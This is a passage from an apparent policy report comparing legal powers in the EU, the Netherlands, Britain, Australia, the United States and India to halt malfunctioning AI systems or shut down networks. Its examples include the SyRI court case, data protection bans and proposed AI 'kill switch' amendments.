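The Act requires regulators to be more independent for the most sensitive uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, the regulator for AI in policing, migration, border control, the courts and elections must be the data protection authority or a body that meets the same legal conditions. It can demand the supplier's documentation and training data and, if those are not enough, the source code. It may not interfere with judges' work, so it could probably tell a court administration to fix its case-sorting software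 but not tell a judge how to decide a case.

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the use of AI by the EU's own bodies, including the policing agency Europol. According to the civil liberties group Statewatch, Europol is adopting machine learning and more advanced facial recognition. The Supervisor can fine EU bodies under certain conditions.

### What the Commission can do about a model

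A general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude may be used in hundreds of government systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a supplier restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these as the most extreme measures in a range that starts with telling the company to meet its obligations. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company.

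The Commission would act against the supplier, and a public body that rents the model would lose access to it. The American letter that took Fable and Mythos offline in June set a deadline of 90 minutes, and a request under Article 93 would probably allow longer. That would give public bodies more warning but make the power poorly suited to stopping an attack in progress.

The 2026 amendments also made the AI Office the only regulator of suppliers that build both a general-purpose model and the system on top of it. If the Dutch agency rents a chatbot that OpenAI built on its own model, the AI Office supervises OpenAI, while the Dutch authority supervises the agency. The Dutch authority can ask the AI Office to act against OpenAI, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Meanwhile, the Dutch authority can presumably still protect Dutch claimants by ordering the agency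 to stop using the chatbot. The AI Office's exclusive role does not cover AI that police and border authorities supply themselves, or AI used in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

### Military and national security uses

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by the army or by a private contractor working for it. If an intelligence service lends its face-matching system to the ordinary police, that use is not exclusively for national security, so the Act covers it and the police need overseers.

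Where the exclusion applies, the power to stop a system comes from national law and varies considerably between countries. The EU's main data protection law also excludes national security. Ministers and commanders can halt their own systems, and in Germany the constitutional limits on using soldiers at home still apply. Some countries have given an outside body binding power over their intelligence services. A temporary Dutch law of 2024, for example, allows the committee that supervises the services to order them to end certain cyber operations. In other countries, a supervisor can only make recommendations.

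Governments also remain bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which every EU member state has signed and which does not exempt the security services. Article 8 protects private life. The state may interfere with it for national security, but only if a law allows the interference and it is necessary in a democratic society. A Dutch court applied the same test in a 2020 case about welfare fraud, but judges tend to give governments more latitude on security.

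### SyRI: a court halts a risk-scoring system

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) was a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Officials at the social affairs ministry devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it to draw up lists of suspects, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). It linked different agencies' records on matters such as work, debts, housing and benefits, and compared them with a secret model of what fraud looks like. When somebody matched the model, SyRI produced a report that the person might deserve investigation. The authorities did not have to tell people about these reports.

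In early 2018 a group including privacy campaigners, a human rights organisation of Dutch lawyers, a council representing benefit recipients and two private citizens sued the state. The country's largest trade union joined them later. The claimants relied on the European Convention partly because the Dutch constitution forbids courts to review whether acts of parliament are constitutional. Courts can, however, refuse to apply an act that conflicts with a binding treaty.

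The Hague District Court found that SyRI clearly interfered with private life under Article 8, because it combined so much information about people who were mostly innocent. The court accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. It then had to decide whether the law struck a fair balance between SyRI's benefits and the intrusion, and it held that a state adopting new technology has a special responsibility to get that balance right.

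The state lost on that point largely because it would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt. As a result, neither the court nor anyone SyRI had flagged could check the state's assurance that the model was simple, or test whether it discriminated against people in the poorer neighbourhoods where the authorities had used it. On 5 February 2020 the court held that the legislation breached Article 8, as The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* explains.

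In the SyRI case, the court declared that the provisions governing the system had no binding effect. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands* describes the remedy as an order to stop using SyRI. The practical result was the same, because a Dutch authority needs a legal basis to process people's records in this way and the ruling had removed it. The government did not appeal. The judgment worked without any technical intervention, but only because officials obeyed it. It also left parliament free to pass a better law for a similar system.

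The case took just under two years from claim to judgment, and SyRI remained lawful to use throughout. Rotterdam's mayor ended his city's project in July 2019, seven months before the court ruled. The claimants could have sought an injunction in summary proceedings, which Dutch courts can hear within weeks, or within days in very urgent cases. But a judge there sets aside legislation only when it is unmistakably unlawful, and the full court needed a long judgment to explain what was wrong with SyRI.

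### Bans by data protection authorities

Data protection authorities can act without waiting for a court. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets them temporarily or permanently ban the processing of personal data, and a separate directive gives them similar powers over the police. Italy's authority used the power against OpenAI in March 2023, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy the next day.

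These powers also apply to public bodies. In July 2022 the Danish data protection authority banned the municipality of Helsingør from processing pupils' data with Google's software for schools, because the municipality had not properly assessed the risks. The municipality had a few weeks to comply, but the new school year was about to begin and teachers had built their lessons around the software. In September the authority suspended the ban while the municipality worked on the problems. The case did not involve AI, but it shows what can happen when a regulator stops a rented system that a public service depends on and has no replacement for.

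A data protection authority can order a public body to stop within hours. In April 2021, Portugal's authority gave the national statistics institute 12 hours to stop sending census answers to the United States. The institute had hired the American company Cloudflare to support its online census, which had opened eight days earlier, and people had complained. The authority used its power to suspend data transfers, which is separate from its power to ban processing. The institute could comply quickly because it could drop Cloudflare and continue the census.

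A ban on processing would work quite well against the Dutch fraud model, because the model cannot score claimants without using their data. The data protection authority could act before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, but it would need to find a breach of data protection law. False accusations of fraud are good evidence of a breach, since the law requires personal data to be accurate. The authority should word the ban narrowly, because a ban on all processing of claimants' data would also stop the agency from paying them. A processing ban cannot stop a system that handles no personal data, such as one that only times traffic lights.

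### Who could act before six in the morning

On Friday night the overseer could stop the fraud model in minutes, and a manager could do it in an hour or two if somebody reached one. An outsider probably couldn't help in time. In the closest precedent, Portugal's authority gave the institute 12 hours to comply, but only after receiving complaints and investigating. Even if the Dutch authority heard about the fault at nine and set the same deadline at once, the agency would have until nine on Saturday morning, three hours after the payments.

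From December 2027, the market surveillance authority could in theory issue an urgent order, but a realistic estimate is a few days, and it could take five weeks. The Commission would take longer still, and it would investigate the supplier. A judge might order the agency to release the money within days, but the people waiting for rent money would need to find a lawyer over the weekend.

The slower routes are much better at stopping a system that works as its owners intended. An overseer at the social affairs ministry would probably never have stopped SyRI, because it was producing the reports the law required. Outsiders had to challenge the law itself, in a court case that took two years.

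A public body can appoint such a person before the EU's timetable requires it. The Dutch agency could now give its night engineer written permission to halt the model and protect her if she halts it by mistake. This would go beyond what the Act will require even in 2030.

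## Britain and Australia: ministers' powers to direct operators or step in

In some emergencies, British and Australian ministers can give orders to private companies, which matters when a government's AI runs on their servers. Britain has a very broad emergency law, but ministers would have to write new regulations to use it. Australia has had a detailed step-in power since December 2021. Its Parliament named the minister who authorises an intervention and the body that carries it out, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency.

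### Temporary laws under the Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets ministers make temporary laws in an emergency. An emergency can be war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security, or any event that threatens serious damage to the environment or to human welfare in at least one region. Damage to welfare counts only if it involves a listed harm, such as loss of life, disruption of health services or "disruption of a supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel".

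The King formally makes the regulations on ministers' advice. If arranging that would cause serious delay, the prime minister, any secretary of state or the Treasury commissioners can make them instead. Whoever makes them must be satisfied that an emergency has happened or is about to happen, that new rules are necessary to deal with it, and that the need is urgent.

Ministers can meet the necessity test for new rules even if a suitable law already exists, provided that law "might be insufficiently effective" or their lawyers could not establish in time whether it applies. Each rule must also be proportionate to the problem it addresses. The minister must declare in writing that the regulations pass these tests and respect human rights.

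Emergency regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can. They cannot ban strikes, conscript people, amend the Human Rights Act or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. But they can allow officials to confiscate property without compensation, and they can give a named person the power to issue spoken orders. In principle, a minister could therefore create a step-in power over a data centre in one evening.

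The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them. If Parliament is in recess, it generally has to meet within five days. Even with approval, the regulations lapse after 30 days. Ministers can then make new ones, but these also need Parliament's approval, so a British government would need a vote roughly every month, whereas an American president can keep an emergency going for decades by renewing it each year. British courts can also strike the regulations down if they breach human rights.

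Ministers did not use Part 2 even during the Covid-19 pandemic. They relied on public health law and a new act of Parliament.

### Would a failed benefits model be an emergency?

Suppose the benefits agency with the faulty fraud model were British. Held payments disrupt a supply of money, so the act covers this kind of failure. It would be hard to call a few thousand held payments across the country serious damage to human welfare, but much easier if Friday's update had stopped every benefit payment.

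The necessity test is the bigger obstacle, because the secretary of state already runs the department and can tell it to switch the model off. British officials have less reason than American ones to worry about which official a statute names. Since the Court of Appeal decided *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* in 1943, courts have generally treated a responsible official's decision as the minister's own. A senior civil servant can therefore usually give the order without consulting the minister, though the engineer on duty at night still needs to know that she should obey it.

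Emergency regulations would be more useful if someone outside the department controlled the system. Suppose the model runs in a commercial data centre near London, its faulty output is spreading to other departments, and the operator refuses to disconnect it because of a contract dispute. A minister could make regulations compelling the operator to act. But lawyers would have to draft them, and the regulations would have to provide for a coordinator in each affected region. Unless the department already had a draft, the regulations would probably not be ready by six in the morning.

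The regulations would be of little use if the servers were in the United States. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, told the Commons in June 2026 that about 55 per cent of central government organisations have more than 60 per cent of their systems in the cloud, mostly with two American companies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, said in the same debate that the government does not track how much it depends on those companies (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). She cited the American order that had cut foreigners off from Fable four days earlier. On the day of the debate, MPs voted by 255 to 77 against making the government publish a strategy on its reliance on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)).

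### The power of direction in the new cyber bill

The debate was about the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update Britain's 2018 rules on the computer systems behind essential services. The bill would extend the rules to data centres and to firms that manage other organisations' technology. They would still not cover most of the public sector, as Martin (2026) notes in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

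Clause 43 of the bill would let a secretary of state direct a regulated company to do something, or to stop doing it, when there is a national security risk connected with its systems. In the Lords, the government proposed extending this power to other organisations that provide essential goods or services, through amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). Under the amendments, ministers could order any organisation covered to disable or remove another supplier's products, much as they made telephone companies remove Huawei equipment. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, could also give the orders.

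With these changes, a minister could order a water company to stop using an AI model that it rents. The minister would normally have to consult the company and the supplier first and give the company a reasonable period to comply, but could skip the consultation and keep the order secret for reasons of national security. This procedure would work better for removing a supplier that ministers have distrusted for months than for stopping a model that fails suddenly outside working hours. An accidental error in a benefits model would also not usually threaten national security.

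### Alex Sobel's "last-resort powers"

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a shutdown power for AI emergencies. *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), published by the UK Parliament, would have allowed regulations to give the secretary of state "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system that it runs. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported the amendment, as did Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation. Even if Parliament had passed it, the secretary of state would not have had these powers until ministers made the regulations.

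To use it, the secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe all of the following:

- there is "a security or operational compromise" to an important network or information system
- an AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it
- the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, severe and large-scale harm to human life, or significant damage to national security

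The word "operational" matters because it seems to cover a malfunction with no attacker, which CISA's emergency directives probably don't cover. The minister could also act when a catastrophe is likely, whereas most of the triggers in the American shutdown bill depend on what a model has already done. But the threshold is high, and a few thousand late benefit payments would be far below it.

Data centre operators would have to install whatever equipment a shutdown requires, provide a secure channel for the minister's orders and hold "regular emergency exercises". The exercises may be the best idea in the amendment, because an operator that has rehearsed a shutdown knows whether the minister's message reaches someone who can turn the machines off, and what else stops working as a result. After a real shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another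 before restarting.

The secretary of state would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving a direction and try to arrange a debate. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. But the amendment provides for notice and court review only when the government goes beyond a direction and acts against an operator that it believes has broken its duties or may be about to. Officials could then close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. They would have to give the operator written notice of "the action taken", which could arrive afterwards, and the High Court could cancel the measures or order compensation.

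An operator that obeyed the minister's first direction would get neither of these rights from the amendment, though it could still apply for ordinary judicial review. It seems backwards to give a suspected offender a clearer route to court than a company that cooperates.

The Commons sent the bill to the Lords without Sobel's amendment. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones and the independent peer Baroness Kidron then proposed a similar clause (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). Their version also covers companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale, so it could apply to a supplier with no data centre in Britain. It adds prison terms of up to two years for operators and suppliers that neglect their duties to prepare. The peers inserted these penalties as a new subsection without updating a cross-reference, so the right to go to court now mistakenly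 refers to the penalties instead of the shutdown measures.

### Why the government refused

Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The Cabinet Office replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC, reports that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo also thought cutting off access would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in America.

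This reply works well against anyone who expects a British switch to stop a dangerous model in California, but it is weak when the AI is running in Britain. If an AI agent in a Manchester data centre is disrupting British hospitals, turning it off helps those hospitals whatever happens abroad. Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, made much the same point in a post on X that Computer Weekly quotes, writing that Britain is "not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug" on threats within its own borders.

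Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that a shutdown switch solves only half the problem, because foreign suppliers can already switch off British systems themselves. His company sells an alternative to those suppliers, but he is right that a minister's power to stop a rented model cannot keep it running when the US government wants it shut off.

The government preferred powers to investigate. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and regulations would set out the details, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that ministers would get very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise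 those that refuse. These powers might reveal a dangerous fault early, but they do not replace a shutdown order once the fault is causing damage.

Peers defeated the government twice in October, over regular reviews of the legislation and a register of hostile foreign powers. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the bill again on 7 December (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026)).

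### Australia's three powers

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers assets such as power grids, hospitals, banks and commercial data centres that store important government data. Under Part 3A, the home affairs minister can authorise the department's secretary, its most senior civil servant, to use three powers. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Responding to Serious Cyber Security Incidents* (2022) describes them.

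The minister must first be satisfied that an incident is affecting a critical asset or is likely to. There must also be a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security, and no other federal, state or territory regulatory system that could provide a practical and effective response.

| Power | What happens | What else the minister must find |
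|---|---|---|
| Information-gathering direction | The company must tell the secretary what is happening on its systems | The information is likely to help the response |
| Action direction | The company must do a specified thing, such as disconnecting a server, or stop doing it | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself, and the direction is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible |
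| Intervention request | ASD's staff do the work on the company's computers | The same, and an action direction would not be a practical and effective response |

The powers become more intrusive down the table. If a data centre's owner is willing to act but doesn't know which machine is infected, an action direction may be useless and ASD may have to search for the machine. Its staff can then copy, alter or delete data, install software, change how a computer works or disconnect it from the network. The company must help them. ASD staff may not use force against anyone, and none of the powers allows them to attack the hackers in return.

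In the Department of Home Affairs' chart of the process, the secretary first applies to the minister for authorisation of a specific action. Before giving an action direction, the secretary consults the company and must be satisfied that the direction is proportionate and technically feasible. For an intervention, the secretary sends the request to ASD, which carries it out.

Before authorising an intervention, the home affairs minister needs the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister, who is responsible for ASD. They can agree orally and confirm it in writing later. No single minister can therefore send the intelligence agency into a private company. The German cabinet rule is similar, but three people can agree by telephone much faster than a whole cabinet can meet. The home affairs minister must also consult the company first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose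 of the intervention.

An authorisation lasts for up to 20 days, and the minister can issue a fresh one. A company that disobeys an action direction may be prosecuted, as may employees who disobey it on the company's behalf. Nobody can sue the company or its staff for damages over something they did in good faith to comply, and ASD's staff have similar protection. An engineer who shuts a system down on her own initiative before the secretary's direction arrives is not covered.

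Review mostly happens after the powers are used. The law firm Lander & Rogers notes that Parliament excluded these decisions from the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act, the statute Australians commonly use to challenge federal officials' decisions. A company can still ask the High Court to rule under the constitution that a minister exceeded the power, but it would have a harder case and little time. After any use of the powers, the secretary must give a written report to Parliament's joint committee on intelligence and security. The committee cannot cancel an authorisation, whereas either house of the British Parliament can end emergency regulations by withholding its approval.

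### What changed in 2024

The government does not appear to have disclosed any intervention by ASD. The powers' first serious test came in late 2022, when hackers stole the personal details of millions of customers from the telephone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. Clare O'Neil, then the home affairs minister, complained that the law had been useless. The companies' systems were still running, and the danger was what criminals might do with the stolen passport and medical records.

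In November 2024, Parliament widened Part 3A to cover the consequences of an incident as well as the incident itself. Information-gathering and action directions now also apply to emergencies other than cyber attacks, such as a flood or an explosion. Intervention requests still require a cyber security incident, which the act defines as involving *unauthorised* access, modification or impairment.

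The fraud model therefore raises the same question in Australia as it does under CISA's power in the United States. If nobody tampered with Friday's update, there was probably no cyber security incident, so ASD could not step in. But under a power in place since 2024, the home affairs minister could authorise an action direction telling a private data centre to disconnect the model if the failure was serious enough to threaten Australia's social or economic stability. Stopping every pension in the country might meet that test.

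Part 3A would rarely be the right power to use on a department's own computers, because the act generally excludes assets that the federal government owns, and the responsible minister can already order those switched off. The act also excludes assets outside Australia, so Part 3A, like the British powers, does not cover a model on American servers.

### Can outsiders stop a system safely?

Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies objected to the intervention power while Parliament was considering it in 2020 and 2021. They argued that government staff who do not know a company's network could easily make an incident worse. Disconnecting one server might cut off customers who have nothing to do with the attack, and new monitoring software might conflict with the company's own or open another way in for hackers.

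The government replied that intervention was a last resort for companies that could not or would not act. Rachel Noble, who then led ASD, gave the parliamentary committee an example of the harm delay can cause. A well-known company had responded to her agency's offer of help by bringing in lawyers. Two weeks later its network was still down and ASD could give it only general advice. Within three months the company was infected again.

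Noble's example is a strong argument for making companies share information, but a weaker one for letting ASD operate their machines. Requiring an action to be technically feasible helps only partly, because a feasible action can still break something. With AI, the risk depends largely on the form of override. ASD could probably disconnect a model from the internet without knowing much about it. Turning off the fraud scoring would be riskier, since that could stop every benefit payment. Consulting the company is the best chance to discover this, but the minister may skip that step when time is short.

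### A broad law or a prepared agency

The British act covers more kinds of failure than Australia's intervention power. It applies whether or not an intruder caused the emergency and regardless of who owns the computer, and it lets ministers write whatever rules the situation needs. Parliament's control is also much stronger. But nobody knows in advance who would carry out the orders. The obvious candidate, the National Cyber Security Centre, mostly gives advice and would receive its powers only after the emergency had begun.

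ASD knows that it may have to intervene, so it can train staff and get to know the companies that run important systems. But the Australian power has a narrower trigger than the British one and receives less public scrutiny. The Australian arrangement looks better for an attack on a data centre that hosts government AI, though ministers might prefer the British one for a malfunction that no legislator foresaw.

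Britain could close some of the gap without new legislation. The government could draft emergency regulations for a failed AI system now, decide which agency would carry them out, and invite data centres to practise. It could not require them to take part, because the 2004 act gives ministers no power over a data centre until an emergency is about to occur.

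## Telephone and internet networks: shutdown powers in the United States, India and China

Britain's emergency regulations and Australia's intervention power have little record of use, so it is hard to tell how well their safeguards would work. Governments have much more experience of shutting down communications networks. American presidents have had the power to close radio stations since 1934 and telephone lines since 1942, but none appears to have used the telephone power since the Second World War. India has much more detailed rules than the United States, yet campaigners counted 65 internet shutdowns there in 2025.

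### Section 706: one trigger for radio, another for wires

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is codified at 47 U.S.C. § 606, under the heading "War powers of President". Congress set a much lower threshold for using these powers over radio than over wires.

| | Radio | Wire |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The president proclaims a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency, or acts to preserve American neutrality | The president proclaims a war or a threat of war involving the United States |
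| What he may close | Any radio station, and certain devices whose signals could serve as a navigational aid from more than five miles away | Any facility or station for wire communication |
| What he may take over | The same stations and devices, for use by any government department | The same facilities, for use by any government department |
| When the power ends | When the president sees fit | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if both houses of Congress pass a resolution |

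In both cases the president must consider the step necessary for national security or defence. Congress probably can no longer end the power early by resolution alone, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot make binding decisions without presenting them to the president.

Section 706 includes a step-in power, which the purchasing and export laws used against Anthropic lack. A president who proclaimed a threat of war and then took over a telephone exchange would be acting in the strongest of Jackson's categories of presidential power, because Congress has authorised such a takeover.

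The owner of a network that the government uses or controls can claim compensation. The president sets the amount, and an owner who disagrees receives 75 per cent of it and can sue for more. If the president values the use of a network at $8 million and the owner thinks it is worth $12 million, the government pays $6 million and the owner can sue for the other $6 million. Congress did not provide compensation for an owner whose station the president closes but does not use or control, so that owner would have to rely on the constitutional ban on taking property without compensation.

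A company that wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $5,000, an amount set in 1951. An individual can be imprisoned for up to a year, or up to 20 years if they intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

Once the president has made the proclamation, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy can exercise most of these powers for him. The office advises on policy, so the government would depend on the companies' own engineers, much as Sawyer depended on the steel companies' presidents.

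### What presidents have done with it

During the First World War, Congress let the president take over wire and radio systems, and the government ran the country's telephones for about a year. That authority had lapsed by the next war, according to a congressional report from when legislators were considering a replacement.

In June 1941 the United States was still neutral, but Franklin Roosevelt had proclaimed a national emergency. The Justice Department, then under Robert Jackson, advised in *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information* that Roosevelt could take over the country's radio stations, or control a station just enough to stop particular messages from leaving the country. The government's lawyers therefore read a power to close stations as including a narrower power to restrict them.

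Roosevelt issued an order on the control of radio stations three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Congress added the power over wire communications in January 1942, and Roosevelt cited it in a later wartime order. Harry Truman revoked the main wartime orders in 1947. Congress last changed the president's powers in 1951, when it clarified that the radio clause covered equipment an enemy could use for navigation.

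### Does section 706 reach the internet or a data centre?

Section 706 of the Communications Act does not mention the internet. But Congress defined wire communication in the Act as sending signals "by aid of wire, cable, or other like connection", including the facilities and services incidental to it. Internet traffic crosses cables, so a cable company's equipment seems to fit that definition. In 2010, the sponsors of a Senate cybersecurity bill argued that the president already had sweeping power to shut down communications networks, and that their bill would make him less likely to use it.

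The law applies less clearly to a data centre. The government could argue that the centre's machines receive, forward and deliver messages, which the definition covers. But a data centre that runs an AI model mostly computes, and sending the answers is a small part of its work. The wire clause also lets the president suspend the Federal Communications Commission's rules for the same facilities, which suggests that Congress had telephone and telegraph companies in mind. A court that applied the major questions doctrine would probably want clearer wording before it let a president seize a data centre under a 1942 law.

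The president would have a stronger legal case for shutting down the cables leading into the building. That would cut off the model's remote users, but the model and any copies elsewhere would keep running.

Mobile towers and satellite terminals use radio, so the president could close them after proclaiming a natural disaster, but he would need at least a threat of war to close the cable to a data centre. The benefits agency's faulty fraud model meets neither trigger.

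### Standard Operating Procedure 303

The Department of Homeland Security has a separate protocol for mobile networks, Standard Operating Procedure 303, which relies on phone companies' voluntary cooperation. It covers the shutdown and restoration of mobile service in a critical emergency, for example to stop someone from setting off a bomb by radio signal, according to a summary by Midpage (2015), a legal research service. A shutdown can cover one area or "an entire metropolitan region", according to the *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff’s Opposition to Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group.

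A public review from 2006–07 outlined the procedure. A state's homeland security adviser or a federal operations centre decides on the shutdown. A coordinating centre then questions whoever made the request to establish whether the shutdown is necessary, confirms that the request is genuine and notifies the companies, which switch off their own equipment. Because a separate body checks that the request is genuine, a forged order is less likely to succeed. But the procedure is not a statute, and it is unclear what would compel a company to comply if it refused.

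In August 2011 the BART transit system in the San Francisco area cut mobile service at some of its stations to disrupt a protest. EPIC asked Homeland Security for the procedure in July 2012, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*. The department released a heavily redacted copy, arguing that the full text would help criminals impersonate officials and get past the checks.

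A district court sided with EPIC, but the D.C. Circuit reversed in 2015. Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015) explains that the government may withhold law enforcement records if disclosure could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life, and need not identify that person. The government could therefore withhold much, and perhaps all, of the procedure. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the department eventually released parts of the procedure, according to EPIC's *Internet Kill Switch*.

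The department had good reason to hide its verification questions, since an impostor who could answer them could cut off a city's service, but less reason to hide the conditions for a shutdown or how long one may last. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials follow the procedure, or how often they have used it, because so much of it is secret.

### India's suspension rules

Section 20(2)(b) of India's Telecommunications Act 2023 allows the central government or a state government to suspend telecom services in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. The suspension must also be "necessary or expedient" on a listed ground such as public order, as Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) sets out. This test is easy to pass because a suspension can be expedient without being necessary.

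The Government of India's *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension Of Services) Rules, 2024* set out the procedure. Suppose rioting breaks out in one district at nine on a Friday night, and the state government wants to stop rumours from spreading by phone.

1. The state's home secretary, a senior civil servant, signs the order. (For the central government, it is the Union Home Secretary.) If unavoidable circumstances prevent this, an official of at least joint secretary rank may sign, provided the home secretary has authorised that official to do so. The order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours.
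2. Whoever signs must first consider whether other reasonable means would work. The order must give written reasons, specify the area and the type of service, and last no more than 15 days. The government must publish it.
3. A police officer of at least superintendent rank sends the order, in writing or by a secure electronic channel, to each phone company's "nodal officer". Every company must appoint one for each service area, state or territory to receive suspension orders and carry them out.
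4. By nine on Saturday night, a copy must reach a review committee, which must meet by Wednesday night. It can set the order aside if it does not comply with the act.

These rules answer all five questions from the start of this report, including who has operational authority, which constitutions tend to leave out. The nodal officer has that authority, and the police know whom to contact. American agencies have no equivalent duty to name a contact for stopping their AI.

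Review is weaker. In an Indian state, the review committee consists of the chief secretary, the law secretary and one other secretary, who cannot be the home secretary. All three work for the government that gave the order. A shutdown of a day or two will usually be over before they have to meet.

### *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*

Some of these safeguards come from a case about Kashmir. In August 2019 the central government revoked the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir and cut off its communications. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor who could not publish normally, went to the Supreme Court.

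In January 2020 the court held that the constitution protects free speech and trade over the internet, so a suspension must be proportionate. Officials may suspend services only when "necessary" and "unavoidable", and must first look for a less intrusive remedy. The judges ruled out indefinite suspensions. The rules then in force did not require the government to publish suspension orders, but the judges held that it must, reasoning that a government must make available any order that affects people's lives, liberty and property.

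The court told the authorities to review their orders but did not restore the connection itself. The authorities kept fast mobile internet off until February 2021, more than a year after the judgment. It was off for 550 days in all, according to Human Rights Watch's *India*.

### How often India shuts networks down, and what it publishes

India has no official count of shutdowns, and private counts use different methods. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, identified 127 in the three years after the Bhasin judgment. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) cites 428 between 2020 and 2024 and reports that most of the state governments responsible still did not publish their orders.

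*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) recorded 65 shutdowns across 12 Indian states and territories in 2025, the country's lowest total since 2017. It recorded at least 313 worldwide, including 95 in Myanmar, where the military government imposed most of them. These counts rely on network measurements, news reports and personal accounts, so they probably miss some shutdowns.

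The legal services organisation SFLC.in reviewed Indian orders from 2025 and 2026 in *Assessing Legality of Internet Shutdown Orders in India under the Telecom Act*. It found that most states now give an end date. But governments sent most orders only to officials and phone companies, and the rules contain no meaningful penalty for failing to publish them. Orders in Uttar Pradesh, Manipur and Assam cited rules that the central government had replaced in 2024. Some orders in Assam ran "until further orders", despite the 15-day limit.

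Some officials also issued orders without the authority to do so. In February 2025 the police superintendent of Jamui, in Bihar, suspended internet services without citing any law. Under the 2024 rules a superintendent may deliver a suspension order but may not make one. In October a deputy commissioner in Assam suspended services across a district. A nodal officer who receives such an order can see that the wrong person signed it, but needs courage to refuse the local police during a riot.

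### Two shutdowns in Delhi in 2026

In July 2026 the Cockroach Janta Party, a protest movement, camped at Jantar Mantar in central Delhi to demand the education minister's resignation over a leaked exam paper. The home ministry issued six orders in seven days suspending mobile internet within about 1.5 kilometres of the site. Each order could comply with the 15-day limit, because the rules limit how long an order lasts but not how many can be issued. On 20 July the Internet Freedom Foundation said that the government had not published any order, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt ordered mobile internet shutdown till 6 pm around Jantar Mantar* (2026).

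SFLC.in asked the Delhi High Court to quash the orders, arguing that they did not identify an emergency or explain why a blanket suspension was necessary. Then the minister resigned, the protest ended and internet service resumed. SFLC.in withdrew its case on 27 July (The Pioneer, *Plea against Internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar withdrawn from Delhi HC*, 2026), so no judge ruled on whether the orders were lawful.

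Less than three months later, the home ministry suspended mobile internet again, for 24 hours within a four-kilometre radius, before a protest against the head of the election commission. This time the Supreme Court took up contempt proceedings over the restrictions, which also affected the metro. The Union Home Secretary, Govind Mohan, apologised unconditionally but defended the measures as necessary for public order, according to Open Magazine's *Delhi protest* (2026). The apology, which came after the protest, suggests that a court that acts quickly can make the responsible official answer personally.

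### China: approval from the top, and little else

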